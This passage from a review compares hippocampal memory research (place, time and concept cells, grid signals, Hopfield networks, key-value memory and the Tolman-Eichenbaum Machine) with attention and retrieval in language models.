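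The most serious objection comes from O'Keefe, whose own theory is at stake. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, point out that every rat did the sound task in one spot. A cell that seemed to respond to 8 kHz might have done so only in that spot, in which case the sound would be a detail on a map of places. They put the share of cells tied to a particular frequency at only 5.5% in CA1 and 9.4% in the entorhinal cortex.

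Other experiments support this objection. Itskov and colleagues trained rats to tell apart four vowel-like sounds on two platforms in the same laboratory, with each sound signalling a left or right turn. Of the cells that responded to a sound, 87% did so for only one of the four combinations of platform and turn. The same group ran a similar test with textures, and 86% of the neurons that encoded texture did so on only one platform. In Komorowski's experiment with odours in two places, only 1 of 52 neurons distinguished the odours regardless of location.

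Rodent evidence suggests that these codes are almost always tied to place, but there are exceptions. In an experiment by Emma Wood and colleagues, 10 of 127 cells responded to an odour and nothing else, although the two most selective cells also depended on location. Sun and colleagues rewarded mice on every fourth lap of a track and found cells that fired most on a particular lap. When the mice moved to a track of a different shape, the cells fired in different places, but 38% of those with strong lap responses still marked the same lap. O'Keefe and Krupic concede that this code appears to be independent of place, though they note that few cells marked any lap after the first.

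Pitch is also an awkward test case because people associate high notes with high positions. In *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features*, Billig, Sedley and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by varying the number of random tones played at once, from 2 to 196, so that the sound ranged from "beepy" to "noisy". They confirmed that listeners did not consistently link this range to a direction in space. In a scanner, 25 people then held one of these sounds in mind for a few seconds and pressed buttons to adjust a new sound until it matched.

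The hippocampus was more active while people adjusted the sound than while they heard similar sounds and judged whether spoken numbers were odd or even. So the human hippocampus takes part in moving along a dimension with no spatial associations. But the right hippocampus represented the target sound people held in mind, while the auditory cortex most strongly represented the sound they were hearing. Place cells represent the animal's current location, so this target representation is not an obvious counterpart to them. Billig and colleagues also raise the possibility that the cells in the rat experiment track progress towards a reward, and would do the same for any dimension.

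### Cells that fire at particular moments

Other researchers kept the animal's position fixed while time passed. Pastalkova and colleagues (2008), in *Internally Generated Cell Assembly Sequences in the Rat Hippocampus*, trained rats to alternate between the left and right arms of a figure-eight maze, with 10 or 20 seconds of running in a wheel between trips. During the run, hippocampal cells fired in sequence, each at its own moment, with at least one typically active at any time. If the cells marked only position, the same few should have fired throughout. The median firing period lasted 0.94 seconds, about as long as a rat took to cross a place field in the maze (1.0 seconds). The sequence also differed before left and right turns, and predicted the rat's choice even when the rat chose wrongly.

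Such regular sequences were rare when rats ran in a wheel without having to remember anything, so running alone is not enough to produce them.

MacDonald, Lepage and colleagues (2011), in *Hippocampal “time cells” bridge the gap in memory for discontiguous events*, used a delay without a wheel. A rat sniffed an object, waited about 10 seconds in an empty compartment, and then met a pot of scented sand. The rat could dig for a reward if the scent went with the object; otherwise, it earned a reward elsewhere by leaving the sand alone. Of 333 cells, 175 fired during the delay, typically at a specific moment. The rats moved around, so the researchers checked whether position explained the pattern. For 87 of the 167 cells in this analysis, the firing rate changed with time even when the rat was in the same place. Most cells' firing depended on both time and place.

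These cells measure seconds poorly, because their firing periods grew longer as the delay went on and the code became less precise. MacDonald and colleagues then roughly doubled the delay in further sessions. Cells that measured time well would either keep firing at the same number of seconds after the start or shift in proportion to the delay. Of 80 cells active during the delay, 29 kept their timing and very few stretched it. Most of the others started firing, stopped, or moved to a new moment, much as place cells do when an animal enters a different room. Nearly all of the cells that changed in these ways kept the new pattern after the delay returned to its original length. The cells seem to encode a particular waiting period more than they measure time.

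O'Keefe and Krupic add that, to their knowledge, no one had put the wheel or treadmill in a second location to see whether the same cells would fire at the same moments. The cells may not encode time at all. In one pair of studies, mice ran in the dark on a featureless treadmill. The firing sequences followed the distance run in 14 of 28 sessions, the duration in 3, and a mixture in 11, and the same cells could switch from one to the other overnight.

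The evidence for order is better than the evidence for duration. In *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events*, rats smelled a series of odours several seconds apart and judged whether each was in the right position. While a rat sampled one odour, its CA1 cells also reactivated patterns for the odours before and after it. This firing was linked to correct judgements. An animal could keep events in order this way without representing how much time separated them.

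### Birds with long necks and the six-fold signal

The best-known evidence for a metric code outside physical space comes from a 2016 study in which Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens tested whether people use a grid code for a space that exists only as an idea. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *How the brain makes sense with mental maps* (2016) describes how 28 people spent several hours playing a computer game where they changed the proportions of a bird. At certain proportions an icon appeared as a landmark. Participants then watched the bird change shape while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen, recorded their brain activity.

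The lengths of the neck and legs are the two axes of this space. If only the neck grows, the bird moves along one axis, and if both grow equally, it moves diagonally. Every change of shape therefore has a direction, like a walk across a floor.

A scanner can't detect a single grid cell, because each small cube of tissue that it measures, called a voxel, contains a great many neurons. Instead, researchers look for a pattern that grid cells ought to produce together:

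1. They record the direction of movement, θ, and the signal in the entorhinal cortex at each moment.
2. They assume that neighbouring grid cells share one lattice orientation, φ. A triangular lattice looks the same after a 60° turn, so if activity depends on whether movement runs along an axis of the lattice, the signal should rise and fall six times as θ goes round the circle. It should vary as cos(6(θ − φ)).
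3. They do not know φ, which can differ from person to person, so they estimate it from part of the data by fitting two simpler waves:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_c\cos 6\theta+\beta_s\sin 6\theta,\qquad \varphi=\tfrac{1}{6}\,\mathrm{atan2}(\beta_s,\beta_c)$$

4. They test the prediction on the rest of the data. If φ is 10°, the signal should be high for movement at 10°, 70°, 130° and so on, and low at 40°, 100° and 160°. The data must be separate, because some orientation will always fit best by chance.
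5. They usually repeat the analysis for other symmetries, such as four-fold or five-fold, which a triangular lattice should not produce.

Another version of the test does not require estimating φ. *Unmasking selective path integration deficits in Alzheimer’s disease risk carriers* compares activity patterns across many voxels for pairs of movements. The prediction is that the patterns will be more similar when the directions are 60° or 120° apart than when they are 30° or 90° apart.

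Constantinescu and colleagues found the six-fold signal while people watched the birds, in regions very similar to those that show it during navigation. The signal was consistent between sessions more than a week apart. Zhang and colleagues, in *Spatially periodic computation in the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit during navigation*, later found it in the entorhinal cortex using invented objects called Greebles. They also found a three-fold signal in the hippocampus that matched a three-fold pattern in how well people performed. *The hearing hippocampus*, a review, lists similar reports for social hierarchies laid out by affiliation and power, for imagined odours, and for written words. Most of these studies rely on the six-fold signal, so the repeated findings make it more credible but don't show what produces it.

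### Why the six-fold signal is indirect

It is not obvious that grid cells should produce a six-fold signal. If the lattices of the cells in a voxel are shifted evenly relative to one another, about the same number of cells fire at any moment whichever way a person walks, so something else must make the signal vary with direction.

In *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,024 grid cells to test three ways these representations could emerge. First, some grid cells may also fire more when the head points along an axis of their lattice. Second, grid cells may fatigue. Movement along an axis activates fewer cells more often, so these cells respond less and total activity falls. Third, neighbouring cells may have similar lattice positions, so the shifts within a voxel do not cancel out.

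All three candidates could produce a six-fold signal under ideal conditions, but the signal's strength varied by orders of magnitude. Head direction explained the signal best, provided that the cells were narrowly tuned and closely aligned with the lattice, though the evidence for that alignment needs confirmation. The available recordings did not show whether fatigue is strong enough, and they did not clearly support the idea about neighbouring cells. The signals from these last two candidates also depended heavily on the simulated person's route, so an experimenter could get a stronger or weaker signal from the same cells by changing the paths.

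This is a bigger problem for bird shapes than for rooms. In the simulation, the direction of movement is the direction in which the head points, but someone lying in a scanner and watching a bird's neck grow does not turn their head. For the best-supported explanation to apply to bird shapes, the brain would need cells tuned to directions of change in a bird's shape and aligned with a lattice over those shapes, and the scanner can't show either.

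Eye movements are another complication. *Hexadirectional coding of visual space* (Nau et al., 2018) found a six-fold entorhinal signal in people who were only following a moving target with their eyes. This extends the code to vision, but it also means that part of the signal recorded when people look at pictures could come from eye movements. For example, a viewer may well look up as a pictured animal's neck lengthens and down as its legs do.

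None of this makes the bird result false. *Repetition suppression* describes the original virtual-reality finding, in which the signal also depended on how fast people moved, as expected from a code for movement. The signal has also appeared repeatedly in two-dimensional tasks, which is hard to explain as noise. Aronov and colleagues' rat recordings could have shown the lattice directly, but they had only one dimension and too few fields. The claim that the brain uses a grid for ideas therefore rests mainly on a signal whose link to grid cells is still uncertain.

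### Concept cells

Recordings from people with epilepsy show that some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, respond to one person, object or place in almost any form. One such neuron might fire for different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for her written or spoken name. These neurons, called concept cells, respond to the kind of content that text is about.

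*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes neurons whose responses are less orderly than a metric map of concepts would predict. On such a map, a cell that fires for one concept should also fire for those near it, and less strongly for those farther away. One neuron that fired for Jennifer Aniston also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not for other members of the cast. Another fired for Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who acted in *Rocky* films, but not for Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. A third fired for an airplane and for Leslie Nielsen, who starred in *Airplane!*. Neighbouring neurons typically respond to unrelated things.

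These links can also form quickly. When experimenters paired an item that a neuron responded to with one that it didn't, the neuron could start to fire for both. In about half of the cases, the new response came as fast as the old one. This suggests that the neuron's tuning had changed, rather than the new item merely reminding the patient of the old one.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga conclude that the hippocampus stores arbitrary links created by experience, while the neocortex stores ordered, hierarchical knowledge, such as that apples are fruit and fruit is food. Arbitrary links fit an associative memory much better than a metric map. But a few surprising pairs cannot rule out a map whose distances depend on personal experience. Experimenters can show a patient only a small sample of the concepts the patient knows, and no one can say how near Kudrow ought to be to Aniston in that patient's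 mind.

Two other findings challenge their account. In 2025 Cao and colleagues reported "feature neurons" in the amygdala and hippocampus, each of which fires for faces that look alike. Such a code would be closer to a map, since nearby positions in the space of facial features would produce similar firing. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that each picture appeared only once and that the criterion for a response was weak. They also argue that the responses came too late, at 438 milliseconds, to reflect seeing rather than remembering.

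The other challenge comes from a report of "index neurons" that seemed to mark a whole imagined episode rather than one item in it. The objection is that the researchers compared encoding and recall in a single trial, and that patients may just have thought of the same item twice. A study with more trials tested memories that shared an item and found no cells specific to the combination. Quian Quiroga has championed concept cells since their discovery, so these replies come from one side of an open dispute. The objections about single trials are still reasonable, and larger recordings could settle them.

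### Place cells as a by-product

Two recent lines of modelling cast doubt on whether even place cells are evidence of a map. If the doubt is justified, place-like firing for sounds is only weak evidence that the brain has a metric for sounds.

Raju, George and colleagues (2024) argue in *Space is a latent sequence* that the hippocampus learns sequences, and that its representation of space results from this learning. Their model receives a stream of observations and no coordinates. Suppose a rat's room has four corners that look the same. The model keeps several hidden copies of "corner" and learns which observations tend to come before and after each copy. After enough walks, each copy stands for a particular corner, because only then can the model predict what comes next. An experimenter who plotted the activity of one copy on a floor plan would see a place field. But the model has learned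 only a graph of what leads to what, without distances or angles. It can still use this graph to plan routes.

This account fits the rat experiments well. Both tasks are sequences in which each step leads to the next, through frequencies to water in the sound task and through moments to a choice in the wheel. Aronov and colleagues suggested that overlapping fields might represent the order and adjacency of steps in a task. The account is harder to reconcile with the regular spacing of grid cells, which a list of neighbours does not require, and with the cells that pointed to the goal on O'Keefe's honeycomb maze.

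Luo, Mok and Love take the more radical view that place cells, border cells and head-direction cells may arise in any sufficiently complex network and may not be needed for spatial cognition. They fed views from a simulated room to artificial neural networks built to recognise objects. Many units behaved like these cell types, even in untrained networks with random weights. After removing these units, they could still work out the viewer's location from the rest.

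Their result is a good reason not to treat a place field as proof of a mapping system. Views from neighbouring spots look alike, so the activity of many units that respond to pictures will also vary smoothly with position. This does not explain cells whose activity changes while their input stays the same. In Pastalkova and colleagues' wheel experiment, the active cells kept changing while the rat's head stayed in one position. The tones from the sound task produced almost no response when they had no consequence for the rat. A network that passively processes its input would not show either effect, so these cells must reflect something the animal has learned or is keeping track of, though not necessarily a map.

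### From two dimensions to text

Outside physical space, the strongest evidence for a metric code, one that preserves distances, comes from continuous two-dimensional spaces that people have practised, such as bird shapes, though it is indirect. Neurons fire in an ordered way for sounds and moments in time, but experiments have not shown that this code preserves the distances between them. For concepts such as people and films, recordings mostly suggest learned links.

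The six-fold method is hard to extend because it needs a single angle for each movement, and so a flat plane to move in. The closest case to text in *The hearing hippocampus* is the work on written words, where a researcher must first choose two dimensions to run this test. Embeddings have far more than two dimensions, and no one has laid them out for a person to explore. An archive also can't be sampled as densely as a room. A rat in a box crosses nearly every patch of floor many times, but a set of notes has only separate points, with no position halfway between "Priya moved to Lisbon" and "the Lisbon office closes in August".

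In earlier work on concept learning, Mok and Love proposed a model that groups similar experiences into clusters, for places and concepts alike. In an open room, where experience is spread evenly, the clusters settle into a grid-like arrangement. In tasks with more dimensions and sparser examples, their arrangement follows the structure of the categories. On this account, grid cell patterns result from evenly spread experience, so there is no reason to expect a grid in a memory for documents.

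Of these recordings, those from concept cells come closest to the content of text. Concept cells respond to a name whether the patient reads it or hears it, and they begin responding to a second item after it has been paired with the first a few times. This supports storing links between items, such as the one from Priya to Lisbon, more than it supports giving every item a set of coordinates.

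## Recall from partial cues: keys, values and attention

Concept cells suggest that the hippocampus stores links between items. A link is only useful if one part of a memory can bring back the rest, as when the smell of a café reminds someone of a colleague they met there. Decades before language models existed, mathematical models showed how connected cells could do this. Language models now depend on a closely related calculation.

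### Separating and completing patterns

Pattern separation and pattern completion have opposing effects, but a brain needs both. Completion lets it recognize the café on each return, and separation keeps its memories of the visits distinct.

Rolls thinks the hippocampus avoids this conflict by using different inputs to CA3 for storage and recall. When an event is new, a few strong connections from the dentate gyrus make an almost random set of CA3 cells fire, so the new code differs from older ones. During recall, the cue arrives through about 4,000 weaker connections directly from the entorhinal cortex. The 12,000 connections from other CA3 cells then fill in what the cue lacks. Rolls reports supporting evidence from animals in which researchers damaged one subregion or disabled a receptor needed to strengthen connections.

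Where completion happens is less certain. In one rival proposal, the direct entorhinal connections play a bigger role than the links among CA3 cells. Rolls replies that the entorhinal connections are far fewer. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) leaves open whether CA3 cleans up a noisy cue by itself or the whole loop between the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex does it.

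### A network that completes patterns

John Hopfield published the best-known model of pattern completion in 1982. A Hopfield network has *d* units, each in state +1 or −1, and a memory *x* is a list of *d* such states. To store *N* memories, the network adds up one matrix per memory:

$$W=\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_n x_n^{\top}$$

Each memory therefore strengthens the connection between two units by 1 if their states agree and weakens it by 1 if they differ. To recall, every unit adds up the states of the others, weighted by these connections, and takes the sign of the total. The network repeats this until nothing changes:

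$$q_{\text{new}}=\operatorname{sign}(Wq),\qquad Wq=\sum_{n=1}^{N}(x_n\cdot q)\,x_n$$

This works because the total in the second equation is the sum of all the stored memories, each multiplied by how well it matches the cue *q*.

Suppose eight units store two meetings. The first four units code the place and the last four code the person.

| Memory | Place | Person |
|---|---|---|
| A: colleague in the café | +1 +1 +1 +1 | −1 −1 −1 −1 |
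| B: neighbour in the library | +1 −1 +1 −1 | +1 −1 +1 −1 |

The cue is the café alone, with zeros for the unknown person: (+1 +1 +1 +1 0 0 0 0). Its match with A is 4 and its match with B is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1, or 0. The total is 4A, whose signs are exactly A, so one step has recovered the colleague from the café. (Most versions also remove each unit's connection to itself, which does not change this result.)

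In memory C, the same person meets a dentist in the same café, and the code is (+1 +1 +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1). Once C is added, the café matches A and C equally well, and the total for the four person units is (0, 0, −8, −8). The two units that distinguish the colleague from the dentist are zero, and the other two give only what the pair have in common. Pattern separation would give each visit its own code from the start, so that a second detail, such as the weather, could make one memory match better than the other.

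Hopfield networks also store few patterns for their size. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit for a network of *d* units at about 0.138*d* random patterns if small errors are acceptable, which is 138 patterns for 1,000 units. When patterns are similar, recall fails with far fewer of them. A network with one unit for each pixel of a 64 by 64 image can store about 565 random patterns, but it can confuse half a dozen similar cartoon portraits.

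Real neurons do better because only a few of them fire for any one memory. Rolls and Alessandro Treves estimated how many patterns CA3 can store from the number *C* of connections each cell receives from other CA3 cells and the sparseness *a*, roughly the fraction of cells active at once:

$$p_{\max}\approx k\,\frac{C}{a\ln(1/a)}$$

The constant *k* is about 0.2 to 0.3. With 12,000 connections and 2% of cells active, Rolls estimates a capacity of about 36,000 memories for a rat. Going over this limit can wipe out much of what the network holds, so the theory needs some form of forgetting.

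### Separate addresses and contents

A Hopfield network uses a memory's content as its address, so a cue has to resemble the content to retrieve it. In the indexing theory that Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed in 1986, the hippocampus stores a pointer to the places in the neocortex that were active during an experience, rather than the content itself. Later, part of the experience reactivates the pointer, which reactivates the rest of the cortical pattern.

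Gershman and colleagues restate this idea as a key-value memory. Each stored item has a key, which is used to find it, and a value, which is the content retrieved. They compare keys to a book's index, which helps readers find subjects but does not explain them. They suggest that the medial temporal lobe stores the keys and the neocortex stores the values.

The simplest version keeps everything in one matrix *M*, which starts at zero. Storing an item adds the product of its key and its value, both written as rows of numbers. Reading multiplies a query *q* by the matrix:

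$$M\leftarrow M+k_n^{\top}v_n,\qquad \hat v=qM=\sum_{n}(q\cdot k_n)\,v_n$$

If the keys and values are the same, the first equation becomes Hopfield's storage rule. Keeping them separate allows the keys to be suited to retrieval and the values to representing content. In a small simulation, Gershman and colleagues trained two-dimensional keys and values to return the right content for each key. The keys for two classes of item moved to opposite sides of the space, which made them easy to tell apart with a query, while the values came to match the content.

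The readout is a blend of every stored value, which is a problem when several keys match about equally well. In the example of the office assistant, the question about Priya's office scored 0.86, 0.82 and 0.70 against the three notes, so a direct blend would be a nearly even mixture. Practical systems therefore put a separation step between the scores and the blend. The usual one is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

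$$\hat v=\sum_n \alpha_n v_n,\qquad \alpha_n=\frac{e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_n}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\,q\cdot k_m}}$$

The number β sets how sharply it favours the best match.

| Separation step | Priya moved to Lisbon | Priya's holiday | Lisbon office closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (scores rescaled to add up to 1) | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Softmax, β = 50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
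| Best match only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Taking only the best match is ideal if the query is free of noise, but with a noisy query, a small change in the scores can select the wrong item.

### Attention as a memory lookup

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation is attention. For each token, the network multiplies its current list of numbers by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens in the context window and blends their values. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and with *D* numbers in each key, the result is

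$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V$$

This is the key-value readout with a softmax and β = 1/√*D*.

Ramsauer and colleagues reached the same formula by starting from a Hopfield network. They wanted it to store more patterns and work with continuous numbers, so they changed its energy function, a quantity that falls with every update until the network settles. The new network can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with *d*, and it typically retrieves one in a single update. Its update rule is transformer attention. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states that attention matches the plain network exactly only if β is 1/√*D* and the three learned matrices leave their input unchanged. Real transformers learn different matrices for keys and values, which makes them key-value memories rather than pure Hopfield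 networks.

The equivalence is mathematical and doesn't depend on any claim about the brain. The exponential capacity holds for random patterns, and retrieval in a single update requires well-separated patterns. When stored patterns resemble one another, the network settles on their average. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads (the parallel attention units in each layer) in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over all stored patterns, while those in higher layers average over a subset. So a typical head is not completing one stored memory, as CA3 is theorized to do.

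The transformer dates from 2017, three years before Ramsauer and colleagues showed that its attention was a Hopfield update, so its success did not come from engineers copying the hippocampus. Ramsauer and colleagues also built new layers from their network. These layers beat the best earlier results on three of four tests of classifying a collection of items when only a few of them matter. This is some evidence that thinking about associative memory can produce useful designs, though the tests did not measure a language model's memory.

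Plain retrieval fits the same scheme. A note's embedding is its key, the text is its value, and the embedded question is the query. Retrieving only the best match corresponds to the last row of the table, but most systems retrieve the top *k* notes. They return each text whole, and the language model's attention then blends the texts in the context window. A language model with an external store therefore does two key-value lookups, one over notes and one over tokens.

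Attention also behaves somewhat like human recall. When people recall a list of words in any order, they tend to follow one word with another that was near it in the list, more often the next word than the previous one. In 2024 Li Ji-An and colleagues found that a standard model of this habit behaves similarly to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came after it. This links attention to a model of human recall, but not to any particular cells.

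### Do brains keep keys apart from content?

Gershman and colleagues assemble several kinds of evidence that they do. In one experiment, Gordon Winocur and colleagues gave rats a shock in one setting. A day later the rats froze only in that setting, but a week later they also froze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the original setting made their fear specific again, unless they had hippocampal lesions. A short reminder should not have restored the detail if the memory itself had become vaguer. The result makes more sense if the content survived and the rats had lost the means of retrieving it.

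Forgetting in people often looks similar. In tests of where on a circle a word had appeared, people became less likely to remember the location at all as time passed, but when they did remember it, they were as precise as before.

People can also tell whether they know something without being able to retrieve it. Lynne Reder found that people took less time to judge whether they could answer a trivia question than to answer it. Making a question's wording more familiar strengthens people's feeling that they know the answer, without improving recall. Gershman and colleagues think a query can match a key even when the value can't be retrieved. Models that compare a cue directly with stored content have difficulty explaining this, because in these models, checking for a memory already means partly retrieving it.

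If the hippocampus holds keys, its codes for easily confused memories should also become less similar. Avi Chanales and colleagues found that as people learned overlapping routes, the hippocampal patterns for the shared stretch gradually became less alike than the patterns for different places.

The clearest case comes from chickadees, which hide food and come back for it later. In 2024 Selmaan Chettih and colleagues recorded activity in the birds' hippocampus and found a distinct pattern, or "barcode", for each of more than 100 hiding places. The pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food. Two items hidden in the same spot had different barcodes, so a barcode can't simply be a code for a place. Barcodes also don't depend on the mammalian hippocampal circuit, which birds lack. They have the properties a good key needs, but they don't show where a chickadee stores the memory's content,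 which the indexing theory would place outside the hippocampus.

People may store events differently, because human concept cells, unlike most rodent codes for items, respond in any context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that separate groups of neurons act together to support memory for an item in its context. In a barcode, by contrast, one group of cells stands for the whole event, and the evidence for human "index neurons" that would work like barcodes is disputed. The brain may still separate keys from values, but Gershman and colleagues call the connections speculative. They also note that no one has tested the theory's prediction that the moving apart of easily confused memories should be reversible.

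### Hippocampal neurons and the words of a story

The most direct comparison with a language model comes from recordings of single neurons in the hippocampus of people listening to stories. Katlowitz and colleagues reported that the response to a word depended on the words before it, and that the influence of each earlier word corresponded to the attention weight a language model gave it. *Open reviews* (2026) finds their preprint broadly convincing but raises a serious objection. Nearby words in a story are related in meaning, so a neuron that responded only to the current word would still seem to reflect the previous ones. Katlowitz and colleagues estimated chance by shuffling the words, which destroys this relationship and may make an ordinary correlation look significant. Some of the effects were also small.

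The review covers the preprint of the paper, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in November 2026. Even if the correspondence with attention weights holds up, it would show that the hippocampus and a language model give weight to similar earlier words, not that neurons compute queries and keys. Any system that follows a story well has to use roughly the same parts of it.

Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People* reports that some hippocampal cells that respond to a particular noun become active again when the reader meets a pronoun that refers to it. This simpler finding fits associative recall at least as well, because "she" is a very partial cue that brings back the code for a particular person.

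Other studies find differences between the brain and language models. Tikochinski, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks*, scanned 219 people as they listened to stories. They concluded that the brain builds up context step by step, while a language model processes a large window of text in parallel. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes another imaging study that compared sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". When word order changed the meaning, language models organised that meaning quite differently from people.

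### Exact copies and reconstruction

Attention has an advantage over any brain because it keeps a separate key and value for every token in the context window, and each new query can reach all of them. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine language models on ten memory tasks. All nine models could repeat lists of 20 digits without a mistake, while people managed 6.88 digits on average. Repeating digits tests short-term memory more than the hippocampus, but the models were also nearly perfect on the other tasks, which included answering questions about stories and planning routes on a memorised map. Restricting a model to notes in a key-value store with four entries generally lowered its scores, bringing them closer to those of people.

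Human recall rebuilds events from both stored traces and general knowledge. Rolls (2024), in *The memory systems of the human brain and generative artificial intelligence*, gives the example of someone remembering a dinner with two guests they had never otherwise known to be on the same continent. Recall might replace one guest with someone who usually accompanies the other, because the neocortex fills in what fits its existing knowledge. A language model can make similar substitutions when it answers from its weights. Plain retrieval avoids this because the store returns the note word for word, although the model may still misread it.

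A transformer learns the three matrices that produce its queries, keys and values by backpropagation, which passes errors back through all its layers. No one has identified a mechanism in the brain that does this. Rolls regards this as a basic difference between the brain and the transformer, since his model of the hippocampus uses only rules in which a connection changes according to the activity of the two cells it joins.

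As an alternative, Tyulmankov and colleagues proposed a rule that writes each new key onto the cell that has gone unused for longest. This rule resembles a type of rapid learning seen in the hippocampus. Other models, such as Vector-HaSH, give the hippocampus fixed addresses that it never has to learn. Researchers do not yet know which of these methods the brain uses, if any, or how neurons would carry out the softmax. Kozachkov and colleagues have suggested that astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, could help.

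The evidence from recall therefore favours giving a language model an associative memory, and language models already have one in attention and another when they use plain retrieval. None of this evidence shows that the model needs a map. The softmax and the top-*k* rule change how much weight each note gets, but never the order of the notes. However large β is, the note about the Lisbon office closing in August stays in third place for a question about Priya. A program could reach it by searching again with the word "Lisbon" from the first result, but that would be two associative lookups in a row, and the store would still contain no record that the two notes are connected.

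## Separating the layout of a situation from its contents: the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

A memory system can connect two items by recording the link between them or by inferring it from the kind of layout they belong to. If Bob has a sister, Cat, and Cat has a daughter, Fran, the system doesn't need to record that Fran is Bob's niece. The rules of family trees imply it, and the same rules work for any other family.

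Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, proposed that the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex use this second method, and built a neural network to show how. The network, TEM, is named after Edward Tolman, who wrote about maps, and Howard Eichenbaum, who thought the hippocampus stores relations of every kind. TEM keeps two codes separate. A structural code represents where one is in a layout, regardless of what is there, and a sensory code represents what is there. In TEM's account of the brain, the medial entorhinal cortex supplies the structural code, the lateral entorhinal cortex supplies the sensory code, and the hippocampus stores the two in combination.

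### A walk around four corners

A town with four street corners shows how this works. In the table, each corner has a structural code of two invented numbers. Moving east or west flips the sign of the first number, and moving north or south flips the sign of the second.

| Move | Structural code | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, +1) | Bakery |
| East | (+1, +1) | Bank |
| South | (+1, −1) | School |
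| West | (−1, −1) | Chapel |
| North | (−1, +1) | ? |

The walker has never gone north from the chapel, so a memory of past moves can't be used to predict which building is there. But the last code is the same as the first, so the missing building must be the bakery.

TEM does this in five steps:

1. It updates the structural code *g* by multiplying it by a matrix for the action taken, $g_{t+1}=\sigma(g_tW_a)$, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. This is path integration, and it works for "sister of" as well as for "north".
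2. It multiplies every number in *g* by every number in the sensory code *x*. The result, *p*, is a code for this thing in this position.
3. It stores *p* at once by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, $M\leftarrow M+p^{\top}p$. This is the storage rule of a Hopfield network.
4. To predict what comes next, it works out the next structural code and uses that as a partial cue. The network fills in the rest of the stored combination.
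5. It extracts the sensory part and compares this prediction with what it actually meets.

With a few simplifications, steps 3 to 5 reduce to a sum over past positions:

$$\hat x=\sum_\tau (g\cdot g_\tau)\,x_\tau$$

In the four-corner town, the final code scores 2 against the bakery's code, 0 against the bank's and the chapel's, and −2 against the school's, so the bakery is the best match.

The memory also works in the other direction. When TEM observes a bakery, it can retrieve the positions where it has observed one before. Small errors in path integration add up, and TEM needs these retrieved positions to correct them.

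TEM learns the matrices slowly by backpropagation, over many environments that share a layout but have different contents, while *M* changes at every step and holds the contents of only one environment. To predict well, the matrices must give each location its own code and produce that same code by every route. For example, the matrix for "uncle" must have the same effect as the matrix for "father" followed by the one for "brother", but not "brother" followed by "father", which leads back to one's own father.

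### What TEM can infer

Whittington and colleagues tested TEM on ordered lists of four to six items, family trees of 15 or 31 people with ten types of relation, and flat grids of up to 127 locations. They assigned the contents at random so that TEM could not guess an item's neighbour from the item's appearance. After training, TEM could take a new list, A > B > C > D > E, and answer "B" when asked which item was three places above E.

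Early in training, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine needed many visits to a location before it could predict what was there. Later it was right on the second visit, even when it arrived from a new direction. Its accuracy followed the share of locations it had visited, not the share of links it had travelled, which is a sign that it had learned the layout. This can greatly reduce the exploration needed. On one small example graph, a learner that knows the rules can infer all 42 links after an 18-step walk through every location.

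These environments are very simple, though. "North" means the same thing everywhere, each action is labeled, and neither the actions nor the observations contain any noise. TEM can apply what it learned about layout to new environments, but the tests used only the kind of layout it had seen in training.

### Simulated cells and real ones

TEM's units came to resemble several cell types recorded in rodents. When the simulated animal wandered at random, some structural units fired in regular lattices of various spacings, like grid cells, and others fired in parallel bands. When it tended to stay near walls, units like border cells appeared. When it tended to approach objects, some units fired at a fixed distance and direction from any object. Units in the simulated hippocampus resembled place cells, and the locations where they fired shifted when the contents of the environment changed.

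Whittington and colleagues also used TEM to predict how place cells change their firing locations between environments. Although these changes seem random, a place cell in TEM should tend to move to a spot where the same grid cells are active, because it fires only where its structural and sensory inputs coincide. They tested this in recordings of place cells and grid cells from the same animals. The correlation between environments was 0.32 across 115 pairs of cells in rats and 0.27 across 64 pairs in mice, compared with 0.31 in TEM itself. Shuffled data rarely produced correlations that high.

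This is better evidence than the resemblance between cell types, because the prediction went against the usual view. The relationship is still weak, explaining about a tenth of the variation. Whittington and colleagues suggest that a place cell may receive input from grid cells of several spacings, or mainly from grid cells of one spacing that the experimenters can't identify. Either would weaken the measured relationship. Bush and colleagues point out that place cells mostly keep their firing places when stable grid activity disappears, which is harder for TEM to explain. TEM could accommodate this if other structural cells, such as border cells, take over, but Whittington and colleagues do not present the model as a realistic account of the biology.

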